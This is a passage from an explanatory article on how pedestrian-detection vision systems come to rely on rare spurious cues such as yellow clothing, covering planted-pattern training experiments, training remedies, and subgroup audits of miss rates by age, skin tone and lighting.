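# Rare spurious cues in deployed vision systems, and how they are found before rollout

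## How a vision system can miss people because of what they wear

A vision system is software that identifies what camera images contain. Carmakers use such systems in driver-assistance functions that brake for pedestrians, and robotaxi companies use them in driverless cars. Engineers train a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, to detect pedestrians from examples rather than written rules. A training procedure adjusts the values until the network's output matches where people have marked pedestrians in many images. The trained network can be accurate on average and still fail on a small group of people who share something incidental, such as the colour of their clothes.

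Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, described one such failure in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026). Koopman's team found that an early perception system (the part of a self-driving car that works out what is around it) had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. The engineering-software company Ansys (2020) had described a similar failure in its magazine. A system that detected pedestrians along a city street missed a worker at a construction site because nothing in its training data resembled the worker's neon yellow vest.

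These are probably two accounts of one finding. The Ansys article was about a testing tool from Edge Case Research, which Koopman co-founded, so the two accounts should not count as independent reports. Neither Koopman nor Ansys named the system or published its error rate or the test data. The case is good evidence that this kind of failure can happen, but it doesn't show how often.

### From labelled images to a miss rate

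A detector is a model that marks where objects such as pedestrians are in an image. To train one, annotators draw a box around every object of interest in a large set of images and name what each box contains. Ansys estimates that labelling one hour of driving footage takes roughly 800 hours of work, and developers label only a fraction of what their test cars record. The network receives each image as an array of pixel values, passes these through layers of arithmetic that respond to edges, colours and textures, and outputs boxes, each with a class, such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The training procedure compares these boxes with the annotators' boxes, adjusts the network's internal values slightly to reduce the mismatch, and repeats this over the whole set many times. The procedure does not distinguish legitimate features from accidental ones, so the network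 comes to depend on colour if colour helps to reduce the mismatch.

Engineers then score the detector on a test set, which consists of labelled images that they kept out of training. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, set out the usual steps. They first choose a threshold and discard every box whose confidence score falls below it. They then match the remaining boxes to the real pedestrians. A box counts as a match if the area it shares with the annotator's box is at least half of the area that the two boxes cover together. Any pedestrian left without a match is a miss, and the miss rate is

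$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{missed pedestrians}}{\text{found pedestrians} + \text{missed pedestrians}}$$

A detector's miss rate depends heavily on its confidence threshold. On about 195,000 pedestrians from 31 European cities, one detector in this comparison, ALFNet, missed 7% with the threshold at 0, 34% at 0.25 and 61% at 0.75. Another, Cascade R-CNN, went from 1.2% to 10.8% as the threshold rose from 0 to 0.75. A low threshold finds more people, but it also keeps detections that are little better than guesses, and a car that acted on all of them would brake when nothing was there.

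A "missed" pedestrian is therefore often one the network picked out, but with too little confidence. If the threshold is 0.5, a yellow jacket can cause a miss by lowering the confidence score from 0.6 to 0.4.

### Spurious cues, rare cues and slices

A spurious cue is a feature that was correlated with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. The standard example is a set of bird photographs in which most waterbirds appear beside water. A classifier (a model that gives a whole image one label) can learn to rely on the water and then mislabel a duck in a field.

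Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, treat an image as produced by two sets of features: invariant features, which determine the label, and spurious features, which do not. The spurious frequency, written γ, is the probability that an example has a spurious feature in it. Water behind waterbirds, for example, has a high γ. A rare cue appears in so few training or test examples that it barely affects average scores. In their example, a training set included an image of Tony Blair against a pink background, and the resulting classifier rated every image with a pink background as more likely to show Blair.

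Yellow clothing fits this definition because people wearing yellow are rare on roads, even though yellow itself is common on signs. A detector can therefore have many chances to learn that yellow usually goes with signs and almost none to learn that a person may be wearing it.

Most research on spurious cues concerns classifiers. Detectors have been studied less systematically, according to *ContextShift* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for them, but they also depend on more than the object itself. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) showed two misses caused by the surroundings, one of a person next to a light pole and one in front of a dark vehicle.

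To see whether a cue does harm, engineers need to look at the examples that share it. A slice is a subset of the data defined by a shared property, such as pedestrians in yellow clothing at night. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) give each object an error of 1 if the model got it wrong and 0 if it got it right. The error rate of a slice is the average of these errors over its members. The shared property is essential because a group made up only of the model's mistakes would have an error rate of 100% but wouldn't help engineers predict which people the model will miss next.

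Gannamaneni and colleagues' results include two slices defined by clothing. In the first, a widely used classifier correctly recognised a person in 94.44% of 202,599 celebrity portraits, but it failed on 69% of the 2,947 portraits of women in hats. Its most common wrong answer was "artifact", and the researchers think it was probably treating the hat as the main object. The mistake is partly understandable, because its training labels put "person" and "artifact" on the same level, and a portrait of somebody in a hat contains both.

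A detector trained and tested on BDD100k, a large collection of driving images, made errors on about 21% of pedestrians who wore dark clothing and whose images were not blurred, compared with about 6% of pedestrians on average. The dark-clothing group contained 508 pedestrians after small, mostly distant figures were removed. Another model, CLIP, labeled the clothing, and in a hand check of 60 samples, about three-quarters of its "dark" labels were correct. The 21% figure is an estimate that corrects for labeling mistakes, so its exact value is less reliable than the size of the gap.

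### Two causes with the same symptom

Koopman gives two explanations of the yellow-clothing failure. In the main text of the 2026 essay, the danger is that a system with no yellow raincoats in its training data will treat anything yellow as a road sign. In the footnote about the team's own finding, the system had trouble with people in yellow because it had apparently not seen them in training. The Ansys article gives only the second explanation. A wrong association and a lack of examples are different defects, but either could make the system miss a pedestrian in a yellow coat.

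Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, offer a way to write this down. Let $y$ be a class such as "person", $x_{\text{core}}$ the features that really make something a person, and $a$ an incidental attribute such as yellow. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

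The first and last factors together give the probability of "person" based on the core features alone. The middle factor is the effect of the attribute. It is above 1 if yellow is more common on people than on other things with the same core features, and below 1 if it is less common.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that an upright outline at the roadside, judged by shape alone, is 90% likely to be a person and 10% likely to be a sign. In the training images, one in five such signs is yellow, but only one in a thousand such people wears yellow. The middle factor for "person" is then about 0.05, and the probability of a person drops from 90% to about 4%. The model has learned the wrong association, but in one sense it has made no mistake, because yellow was strong evidence of a sign in its training images. If one in ten of those people had worn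 yellow, the probability would have stayed above 80%.

Suppose that yellow is as rare on signs as on people. The middle factor is then 1, so the colour gives no reason to doubt that the figure is a person. A network may still fail solely for lack of examples. Training included almost no yellow torsos, so the network's output for one is close to arbitrary.

Yang and colleagues distinguish these situations. A spurious correlation is an attribute that predicts the label in training but not afterwards. Attribute imbalance means that the attribute is too rare in training, and another category covers attributes that are absent from training. They also warn that real datasets often have several of these problems at once. One can contribute to another, as in the invented numbers, where yellow predicted "sign" so strongly partly because so few people wore it.

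The distinction matters in practice because existing remedies help with some of these problems and not others, as Yang and colleagues found after training more than 10,000 models with 20 different methods. The two causes should also produce different errors. If a detector has learned that yellow means sign, it should sometimes label a person in a yellow coat as a sign, and a purple coat, equally rare in training, should cause fewer errors. If it has merely seen too few examples, purple should cause about as many errors as yellow. Testing this requires images of the same person in different clothes, which are hard to get. The simulator experiments in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) raised the question of how clothing affects detection scores but left it open because such images were lacking. No published evidence settles which cause was at work in the system that Koopman's team tested.

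Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, uses "edge case" to mean anything that the training data under-represents or leaves out, however common it is in the world. High-visibility vests are an everyday sight, yet they are edge cases for a system whose developers kept their recording cars away from construction zones. The essay lists "people dressed in yellow" under novel attributes of common objects, separately from truly strange things such as an elephant on a city street. The definition is useful because it directs attention to the training data, which a developer can inspect. It becomes less useful when Koopman adds that, equipment defects aside, any mistake by an autonomous vehicle is by definition an edge case. Calling a mistake an edge case then no longer explains it. The term also doesn't distinguish a wrong association from a lack of examples.

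### When the sensor cannot see the person

Koopman's exception for equipment points to a third possibility, that the sensor fails to give the model the data it needs. A lidar measures distance by sending out laser light and recording what comes back. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes orchard trials in which a lidar often returned no distance for the reflective strips on high-visibility vests, so the developers had to locate the wearer from the points around the strips. More training images of people in vests would not have restored the missing measurements.

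High-visibility vests usually combine bright fabric with reflective strips, so when a system misses a worker in a vest, it is hard to tell which feature caused the miss. Ansys blamed the neon yellow. In other tests, production cars missed a dummy in reflective clothing. A researcher at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US safety body, thought the moving strips "probably confounded their sensors", but the cause is not clear, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*. The cause of misses in the dark-clothing slice is also hard to identify. Many of the BDD100k images show night scenes, where a dark coat may leave the camera with very little contrast to record, and that could explain a miss without any spurious cue.

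### Why a good average does not settle the matter

An overall miss rate weights every pedestrian in the test set equally. If almost none of them wears yellow, a detector can miss all who do and its score will barely change. When the score improves from one version to the next, a developer can't tell from it whether the new version detects people in yellow coats better or worse. Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic* warns that single averages over a whole test set support few conclusions, if any, about a model's weak points.

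The obvious remedy is to score each slice of the test set separately, but this has two problems. Annotators mark where pedestrians are but rarely what they are wearing, so pedestrians in yellow can't be scored separately until somebody thinks to do it and pays for the labels. The test images also usually come from the same recording drives as the training images. If those drives avoided rain and roadworks, the test set has the same gap as the training set, and no way of dividing the results will reveal the failure.

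To find such a failure before release, a developer therefore needs methods that do more than average over the available images. Once the system is on the road, every car that runs the same model has the same blind spot, and as Koopman notes, more vehicles driving more miles in more cities will encounter more of the situations that training left out. This raises the question of whether deployment at that scale changes the nature of a rare failure or only makes it happen more often.

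## Training experiments that plant a rare cue on purpose

Outsiders can't count the yellow signs and yellow coats in a carmaker's training images, so they can't tell how many it took to cause a failure. Researchers get around this by planting a cue in a known number of training images, training a network and checking whether it relies on the cue. Yang and colleagues used this method in their 2022 study of rare spurious correlations to find out how few images are enough. Security researchers had already planted patterns in training images to show how an attacker could compromise a network, but they often altered a fixed share of the images, which doesn't show the smallest number that has an effect. At about the same time as Yang's study, Hartley and Tsaftaris also measured associations learned from a few examples, but they did not examine the consequences or try to prevent them.

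### How few examples it takes

Yang and colleagues used three standard collections of small images, each with ten classes. MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion (items of clothing) have 60,000 training images each, and CIFAR10 (photographs of animals and vehicles) has 50,000. The researchers chose a target class, such as "airplane", picked some of its training images at random and added the same pattern to each. They altered 0, 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 100 images, and in some runs up to 5,000. No training image from any other class had the pattern.

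The researchers tried seven patterns. Three were small marks, such as a square in the top-left corner. Three were random noise over the whole image, at increasing strength, and the last resembled the main shape of a different class. For each setting, they trained five networks with different random seeds so that one unusual run would not decide the result.

To measure what a network had learned, they compared its output for each test image with and without the pattern. Let $f_c(x)$ be the probability that the network gives to the target class $c$ for an image $x$, and let $x'$ be the same image with the pattern added. Then

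$$\text{spurious score} = \text{share of test images for which } f_c(x') - f_c(x) > \varepsilon$$

The threshold ε is one divided by the number of classes, which is 0.1 here. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a frog a 2% probability of being an airplane, and adding the pattern raises that probability to 15%. The difference of 0.13 exceeds ε, so the photograph counts towards the score, even though the network may still label it "frog". A rise to 10% would not count. A high score therefore means that the pattern shifts the network's output on many images, but not necessarily that it changes their labels.

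With the strongest noise pattern, altering three images instead of none raised the score significantly on all three collections and for both target classes tested. In some cases, altering one image out of 60,000 was enough. The CIFAR10 networks learned patterns even though training randomly shifted each image, which kept changing the pattern's position.

The small marks had less effect, which limits the main result. With fewer than 100 altered images, simple fully connected networks learned the most visible small mark. ResNets and VGG16, which are closer to the networks in real vision systems, hardly learned it. The simple networks classified digits and clothing, while the ResNets classified photographs, so the images could explain part of the difference. Size made little difference within a family of networks, and networks with more parameters were not always more susceptible.

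Accuracy on ordinary test images barely changed, staying between 87.6% and 89.3% across all the CIFAR10 networks in the main experiment, which were trained with 0 to 1,000 altered images. Accuracy fell when the researchers added the pattern to test images of the other classes, partly because strong noise confused even networks that had never seen it in training. Accuracy on these images began to drop further at around 10 to 100 altered training images, or roughly 0.02% to 0.2% of the training set. One to three altered training images could shift the probabilities, but it usually took more to produce wrong labels. A shift in probabilities could still matter for a detector with a confidence threshold.

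### The same test with natural scenes

A square in a corner is an artificial cue, so Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with NICO++, a collection of 55,838 photographs. Each photograph is labelled with one of sixty object classes and one of six contexts (autumn, dim light, grass, outdoors, rock or water). They removed every training image with one context, such as autumn, and then put back a few from a single class, such as airplanes. They trained a ResNet50 that had already learned from ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. They then counted how many autumn pictures of other things, such as bears, the model labelled as airplanes.

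The experiment tested nine pairings of a class with a context, with five training runs for each number of added images. In five of the nine pairings, adding ten images, about 0.02% of the training set, was enough to raise the number of wrong labels significantly. Bicycles on grass needed twenty. A hundred images had a significant effect in every pairing that used dim light or grass as the context.

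This experiment helps separate the two possible causes of the yellow-clothing failure. The comparison network's training set contained no autumn pictures, so bears in autumn were unfamiliar to it too. Unfamiliarity cannot explain why adding ten autumn airplanes to the training set made a network misclassify more bears as airplanes. The network trained with those airplanes had learned a wrong association. However, the significance tests establish only that the errors increased, and in four of the nine pairings, adding ten images had no clear effect.

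### Which cues a network learns most easily

The patterns that changed the images most were the easiest to learn. Yang and colleagues measured the size of a change by its norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. On CIFAR10 the faintest small mark had an average norm of 0.84 and the strongest noise pattern 23.2. The correlation between a pattern's norm and its average spurious score was 0.91 on MNIST, 0.84 on Fashion and 0.98 on CIFAR10.

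A pattern that changes many pixels strongly is easier to learn because a network's first layer multiplies pixel values by adjustable weights and adds up the results, so small changes to many weights are enough to produce a large response. Noise patterns are also spread over more pixels than small marks, and the researchers suggest that this spread itself makes a pattern easier to learn. But there were only seven patterns, and the widely spread ones mostly had larger norms too, so the two effects are hard to separate.

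They also analysed a much simpler case mathematically. It has two classes, and each is a cloud of points around a centre, at $x_{\text{inv}}$ for the target class and $-x_{\text{inv}}$ for the other, with variance $\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2$. The cue has coordinates of its own. These are zero on average, except in a share γ of the target class, where their average is $x_{\text{sp}}$. Their variance is $\sigma_{\text{sp}}^2$. The classifier is a linear regression fitted to the labels +1 and −1 with unlimited data. For small γ, adding the cue to an example then raises the classifier's output by about

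$$\frac{\gamma}{2} \cdot \frac{\|x_{\text{sp}}\|^2}{\sigma_{\text{sp}}^2} \cdot \frac{\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2 + \|x_{\text{inv}}\|^2}$$

(The paper prints $\|x_{\text{sp}}\|^2$ in the last denominator. This looks like a misprint, because its own equations lead to $\|x_{\text{inv}}\|^2$.)

The middle factor is the strength of the cue relative to how much it varies from one example to the next. It can be in the hundreds and so make up for a tiny γ. The last factor is larger when the true feature is noisy, so a classifier then relies more on the cue.

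Yang and colleagues describe a "phase transition" between zero and a few examples. In the model, this is a steep but continuous rise, and only a cue that is identical every time ($\sigma_{\text{sp}}^2 = 0$) produces a true jump. With a middle factor of 500 and a true feature whose variance is half its squared strength, the full solution gives a shift of about 0.07 if 0.1% of the target class has the cue, 0.24 at 1% and 0.35 at 10%, so most of the effect appears at low percentages. The researchers don't claim that the result carries over to neural networks. The model also describes shares of an unlimited data set, so it can't confirm that one or three images are enough.

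### Why a network uses a cue it does not need

In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2021) found that classifiers may rely on a spurious cue even when the true features determine the label perfectly, as when an airplane's shape is enough to identify it. They identified two reasons for this.

Geometric skew is one reason a classifier can come to depend on the background even when shape alone would work. In a set of photographs, for example, most cows might stand on grass and most camels on sand, with a few exceptions. Some training methods look for the smallest weights that put every training example on the correct side of a boundary by a fixed margin. Separating all the animals by shape takes large weights, because a big collection contains many pictures that are hard to classify that way. The exceptions are easier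 to separate by shape because there are fewer of them. The classifier can therefore keep its weights smaller overall by using the background for most pictures and giving shape only enough weight to classify the exceptions.

The other reason, statistical skew, comes from the way training proceeds. Let the cue take the value $+B$ or $-B$ and agree with the label in a share $p$ of the training examples. The first training step changes the weight on the cue in proportion to

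$$pB - (1-p)B = (2p-1)B$$

This change is zero if the cue agrees with the label half the time, and $0.9B$ if it agrees 95% of the time. Later steps can undo the change, but they become smaller as the classifier fits the data better. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that for linear classifiers the cue's relative influence shrinks in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time, so training for a million steps instead of a thousand would only halve it. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes a similar process in ordinary classifiers. Once a cue lets them fit most examples confidently, those examples provide little further pressure to learn the true features.

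Nagarajan and colleagues tested both explanations on neural networks. To isolate statistical skew, they took a balanced set and duplicated the images in which the cue agreed with the label until these outnumbered the others ten to one. The network relied more on the cue, even though the copies added no new shapes to separate. In another experiment, most pictures of cats and dogs had a blue tint and a minority had a green one, and the tint was unrelated to the animal. Accuracy still fell by 20 points when every test picture was green. The researchers attribute this to a link between the label and the difference between two colour channels, which nobody would find by looking at the pictures or counting the colours in each class.

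Both skews concern cues that most of a class shares. If only three images out of 60,000 have a pattern, they hardly affect the average training step, so statistical skew is a weak explanation for what Yang and colleagues found. The geometric argument applies better to rare cues, because using a cue can be an easy way to fit a few difficult images.

In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) trained a network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and used its errors early in training to rank the images by difficulty. They then drew a line through the centre of 100 images of one class, which is 0.2% of the training set, and trained a new network. At test time they drew the same line on every image of another class. When the 100 training images were the hardest of their class, the network misclassified almost all of these test images. When they were the easiest,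 it made almost none of these mistakes, even with a thicker line.

With easy images, the network relied on the line during the first few passes through the data and later stopped, but with hard ones it kept relying on the line throughout training. On the hard images, the line helped reduce errors that the network could not easily reduce by recognising the object. This fits the last factor in the formula above, which grows as the true feature becomes noisier.

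A test with portraits gave a similar result. Mulchandani and Kim trained a classifier to tell men from women on images in which 10% of the men and none of the women wore eyeglasses. When no one in the training set wore glasses, the classifier did well on women with glasses. Adding just a few men with glasses significantly reduced its accuracy on these women. Removing the hardest tenth of the men with glasses restored much of the lost accuracy, but removing the easiest 97% did not help.

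If this holds for street scenes, the number of examples with a cue is a poor guide to the risk. A few yellow signs that are distant, half hidden or blurred by rain could do more to make a detector rely on yellow to identify signs than thousands of clear ones. None of these studies tested this on driving images.

### Remedies during training

The usual remedies for a spurious cue rebalance the training data so that the cue no longer predicts the label. Developers have to know about the cue to do this, and a rare cue is hard to notice, so Yang and colleagues tried methods that don't require knowing about it.

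Weight decay adds a penalty for large weights, so the penalty on a weight that helps with only three images may outweigh its benefit. Input noise randomly disturbs the training images, which makes a faint pattern less reliable. At suitable settings, both methods lowered the spurious score and improved accuracy on images with the pattern, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of each training step, did not help without reducing accuracy. None of the methods removed the association completely. Differential privacy, a form of training that provably limits the influence of any small group of examples, could do so in principle, but it often reduces accuracy substantially.

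Deleting the altered images after training worked even less well. The researchers trained networks with 3 to 100 altered images in the training data, then removed those images and trained for another 70 passes through the remaining data, as many as in the original training. The spurious scores hardly changed. A second method, which estimates how the network would have turned out without the images, also failed. Finding the altered images and resuming training without them may therefore not remove the problem.

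*Complexity Matters* (2024) offers a possible reason. In its experiments, separate parts of a network learned the spurious and the true features, and the network kept the spurious ones even after it had fully learned the true ones. This may still be consistent with Mulchandani and Kim's test, where the network stopped making mistakes on the easy images, because a network can retain a feature internally but give it little weight in the final answer. That would also explain why retraining only the last layer, which combines the features, can work well against known cues.

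Mulchandani and Kim propose removing the hardest training images of each class before training, without checking which contain a cue. This worked in the portrait test and in one with winter scenes. It doesn't work when a cue is strong and common, because the cue then makes images easy to fit, and the hardest images are mostly those without it. Their method then needs labels showing which images have the cue. On the waterbird photographs, accuracy on the worst group rose from 75% to 91%, while average accuracy fell from 98% to 92%. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) addresses the problem by scoring the difficulty of the true and the spurious features separately. Fazla and Hashemi report better results than earlier methods with as little as 10% of the training data, but their method is designed for cues that dominate the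 training set.

Removing hard images seems risky for a pedestrian detector, because the hardest images probably include people who are far away, partly hidden or oddly dressed, and a detector needs more of these. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) raises a related concern about any method that discourages a network from memorising individual examples. If a class has too few examples, the features they share may be coincidental. A network that can't memorise has to rely on those features, and it does worse on new images. Weight decay could therefore suppress a rare spurious cue but also make rare, genuine cases harder to learn.

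In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that higher learning rates, which move the weights further at each training step, made many kinds of networks less dependent on spurious cues. The benefit matched or exceeded that of weight decay and several other settings, and combining a high rate with weight decay could improve results further. According to the paper's supplement, the choice of rate changed accuracy on digits with misleading colours by about 4 points for a simple network and about 31 points for a ResNet50.

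The explanation depends on counterexamples, which are training images where the cue points to the wrong class. Early in training, a network relies on the cue and gets these images wrong. A high learning rate makes its outputs grow quickly, so it is confidently wrong, and the standard loss function penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A few counterexamples can then dominate the training step and make the network rely less on the cue.

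Barsbey and colleagues also found that networks trained at high learning rates on ordinary CIFAR images relied less on backgrounds, which they take as evidence that high rates counteract hidden or rare cues in normal data. That evidence is indirect, because they did not know which cues those images contained. The cues they planted were common, with counterexamples usually making up 2.5% to 10% of the training set. The mechanism needs counterexamples, and the experiments of Yang and colleagues had none. A high learning rate would not obviously help a detector whose training images include no people in yellow.

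### Tests on vision-language models

Vision-language models learn from images paired with text, often billions of pairs from the web, and can classify images without further training. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested whether so much data makes spurious cues less of a problem, using 194 publicly available models with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters.

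Their hardest test used pictures of cars pasted onto city or country backgrounds together with a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The models had to tell city cars from country cars, even when a pickup appeared on a city street beside a traffic light. The researchers scored each model by its accuracy on its worst combination of car, background and object. Average performance was again a poor guide to dependence on cues. Three models scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet, a standard test of general recognition, but their accuracies on their worst combinations were 31%, 74% and 86%.

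Larger models did better on ImageNet, with a rank correlation of 0.68 between size and accuracy. Size had almost no correlation (0.05) with worst-group accuracy on the car pictures. The amount of training data predicted worst-group accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.41, and so did the data's quality. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 79%, against 54% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size, although the models may also have differed in other ways.

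*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about images, using 124 spurious patterns found in real pictures. Even the best models of the time often relied on these patterns. Further training on synthetic examples helped the models with unseen patterns but reduced their overall performance.

Both studies tested cues that the models had already learned from an unknown number of training images. They show that large models also learn spurious cues, but not how few images would teach such a model a new one. The finding that one to three examples can be enough comes from far smaller networks, and these two studies neither confirm nor refute it for models trained on billions of images.

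### From planted patterns to clothing on a street

A planted pattern has the same pixels each time, whereas a yellow coat changes with the light, the wearer's posture and the distance. In the mathematical model, this variation increases $\sigma_{\text{sp}}^2$ and weakens the effect, so a coat should take more examples to learn than a fixed pattern. The autumn scenes in NICO++ also varied naturally, and ten examples were enough in about half the pairings. But those scenes filled the whole picture, while a coat on a distant pedestrian covers only a few pixels, more like the small marks that ResNets hardly learned. The coat may still fill much of the region that a detector uses to determine whether a person is there.

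All these experiments used models that label whole images. A detector also has to locate the object, and its training images contain large areas of background from which it can learn other accidental associations. It is unclear whether these differences make rare cues easier or harder to learn.

The yellow-clothing case also differs because yellow is rare only on people, whereas the cue that Yang and colleagues planted was rare everywhere. A developer therefore needs to know how many people in yellow are needed to break the link between yellow and signs. The planted-pattern experiments had no counterexamples, and Barsbey and colleagues rarely used fewer than one in forty. People in yellow could easily be rarer than that in street footage.

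## Audits of labelled subgroups: pedestrians and chest X-rays

Planting a cue requires control over training, but outside researchers usually have only the finished model, so they start from its errors. In a subgroup audit, people label each pedestrian or patient in a set of test images with an attribute such as age. They then run the unchanged model on the images and compute its error for each group.

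For pedestrian detectors, auditors usually report the difference between the miss rates (MR) of two groups, which they call the equal opportunity difference:

$$\text{EOD} = \text{MR}_A - \text{MR}_B$$

If a detector misses 40% of the pedestrians in group A and 25% of those in group B, the difference in miss rate is 15 percentage points. The calculation excludes false alarms because a box drawn where nobody is standing can't be assigned to an age or skin-tone group.

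As with yellow clothing, such a gap can come from scarce training data or from a spurious cue. It can also arise because people in one group look smaller in the image or stand in poorer light. Auditors need further comparisons to tell these causes apart.

### Children and apparent size

*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) was an early audit that used INRIA, a collection of photographs of people in towns. Brandão labelled each of 589 pedestrians in the test images as a child or an adult and as male or female, then compared the published results of 33 detection methods. Of these, 27, including the 24 most accurate, missed children more often than adults. The average gap was about 4 percentage points, or 7 for the 24 most accurate. Most methods also missed women slightly more often than men, but that difference was not significant.

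The agreement among the 27 methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because all of them were tested on the same children, who numbered about 41 and made up only 7% of the pedestrians. Four percent of 41 is fewer than two children, so a few awkward pictures could have shifted most of the methods' results in the same direction. Only two of the methods were deep networks, the type that dominates today, and the photographs did not come from cars, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

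Brandão suggested several explanations. Children are smaller, and detectors do poorly on small figures. Children also run, play and bend down more, so their postures vary more. They may also be scarce in training photographs, partly because they are at school for much of the day. One result suggests that training data matters. Six methods trained on INRIA and another collection, Caltech, had an average gap of about 10 points, while two methods trained on a set listed as "INRIA+" missed children less often than adults. But only two methods used INRIA+, and the methods also differed in design.

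Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, ran a much larger audit. They tested eight deep-network detectors on 8,311 images from four sets of driving data. Two annotators independently labelled age and gender, and a third person settled disagreements. They labelled only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed, because it is hard to judge the age of a distant or half-hidden figure. This gave 20,115 age labels, 591 of them for children.

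In the revised version of the study, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the detectors missed on average 43.89% of the children and 23.75% of the adults, so they missed children about 85% more often. Every detector missed children more often than adults.

The relative gap was largest for the best detectors. Faster R-CNN missed about 5% of adults and 26% of children, a ratio of five to one. PRNet missed about 44% of adults and 61% of children, a ratio of 1.4 to one. The gap in percentage points was also slightly larger for Faster R-CNN, yet no detector missed fewer children. Brandão had noticed in the 2019 audit that the most accurate method also had a wide gap but still found more children than the runner-up. A developer who picked the detector with the smallest gap could therefore choose one that misses more children.

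Li and colleagues attribute the age gap to size. They found that children had smaller bounding boxes than adults, and that missed pedestrians had smaller boxes than detected ones. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because children and missed pedestrians may have other things in common. A stricter test would compare children with adults of the same height in pixels.

In the simulator experiments in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, researchers placed similarly dressed computer-generated adults and children in the same virtual town, under the same levels of fog, and ran one detector on the images. The detector did worse on children overall, but close to the car its confidence scores were as high for the children it found as for the adults. This suggests that much of the gap comes from how small children look at a distance. However, the experiments used only three types of figure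 for each body size, so they can't exclude other causes.

Scarce data may also contribute. Children made up 3% of the age labels, and the training images may have contained similarly few. To check for imbalance, Li and colleagues randomly removed adults from the test data, leaving 80%, 60%, 40% or 20% of them, and the gap hardly changed. This check could not show whether scarcity was the cause, because removing adults from the test data doesn't affect what the detector has learned. It should also barely change the adult miss rate, which is an average within that group. Testing for scarcity would require retraining the detectors on more images of children.

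### Skin tone and lighting

The title of the 2023 version refers to another result. The detectors missed people with dark skin more often than people with light skin, by an average of 7.52 points. Almost all of this average gap came from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, which had gaps of 30.71 and 28.03 points. Results for the other six ranged from 3.4 points worse for people with dark skin to 2.7 points worse for people with light skin.

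In the revised version, the average gap by skin tone is 0.44 points, and YOLOX misses fewer than 6% of either skin-tone group at every level of image contrast. In the first version, YOLOX and RetinaNet both missed exactly 38.78% of people with dark skin, which would be an odd coincidence for two different networks. An error in processing their results seems more likely than a real weakness in the detectors, so the 7.52 figure is best left unused.

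*Fairness in Autonomous Driving* shows that a gap in detection by skin tone can depend on the choice of images. It tested a person detector on FACET, a set of 32,000 photographs labelled by reviewers for people's apparent skin tone. Over the whole set, the detector found people with lighter skin more reliably. When the test was limited to photographs in which everyone labelled had the same skin tone, the detector did better on people with darker skin by every measure except its confidence in correct detections. The detector was the same in both tests, so the difference must have come from the photographs, for example from who appeared together and in what kind of scene.

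Lighting had a clearer effect. Li and colleagues found that all eight detectors missed more women than men at night, and the difference was significant for six of them. By day, ALFNet missed about 24.5% of both men and women. At night it missed 57% of men and 63% of women. Poor visibility alone doesn't explain why it missed more women. Clothing, height or position on the street could differ between men and women in ways that matter only in the dark, and the labels cover none of these.

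Even the general decline at night may be due partly to a lack of night images in training, and not only to darkness. The copy of ALFNet that Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested in 2025 was trained on CityPersons, a collection of daytime images. If Li and colleagues used the same copy, its training data lacked night scenes. The share of adults missed rose from 27% by day to 65% at night for ALFNet, but only from 6% to 10% for Faster R-CNN, which was trained to recognise many kinds of object.

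The effect of night on the age gap is also uncertain. In the first version, the average gap between children and adults widened from 22 to 27 points at night. But for the four detectors designed specifically for pedestrians, whose results for children are the same in both versions, the gap narrowed from about 20 to 18 points. A detector that misses 65% of adults can't do much worse on children in percentage points.

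The average age gap was almost the same in dry weather (21.3 points) as in rain (21.6 points). *Bias Behind the Wheel* nevertheless suggests that rain may reduce the bias against children, because three of the four pedestrian-specific detectors no longer had a significant age gap in wet weather. All the children's miss rates in rain are multiples of 5%, which suggests that there were only about 20 children. With so few, a significance test can easily fail to detect a gap of this size.

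### Posture and direction

Khoshkdahan and colleagues labelled posture with rules they wrote, rather than by hand. The European street images they used already included the positions of 17 joints for each pedestrian, and the rules derived posture from these. For example, legs counted as aligned if both knees were nearly straight and the legs were close together. In this way they labelled about ten times as many pedestrians as Li and colleagues had.

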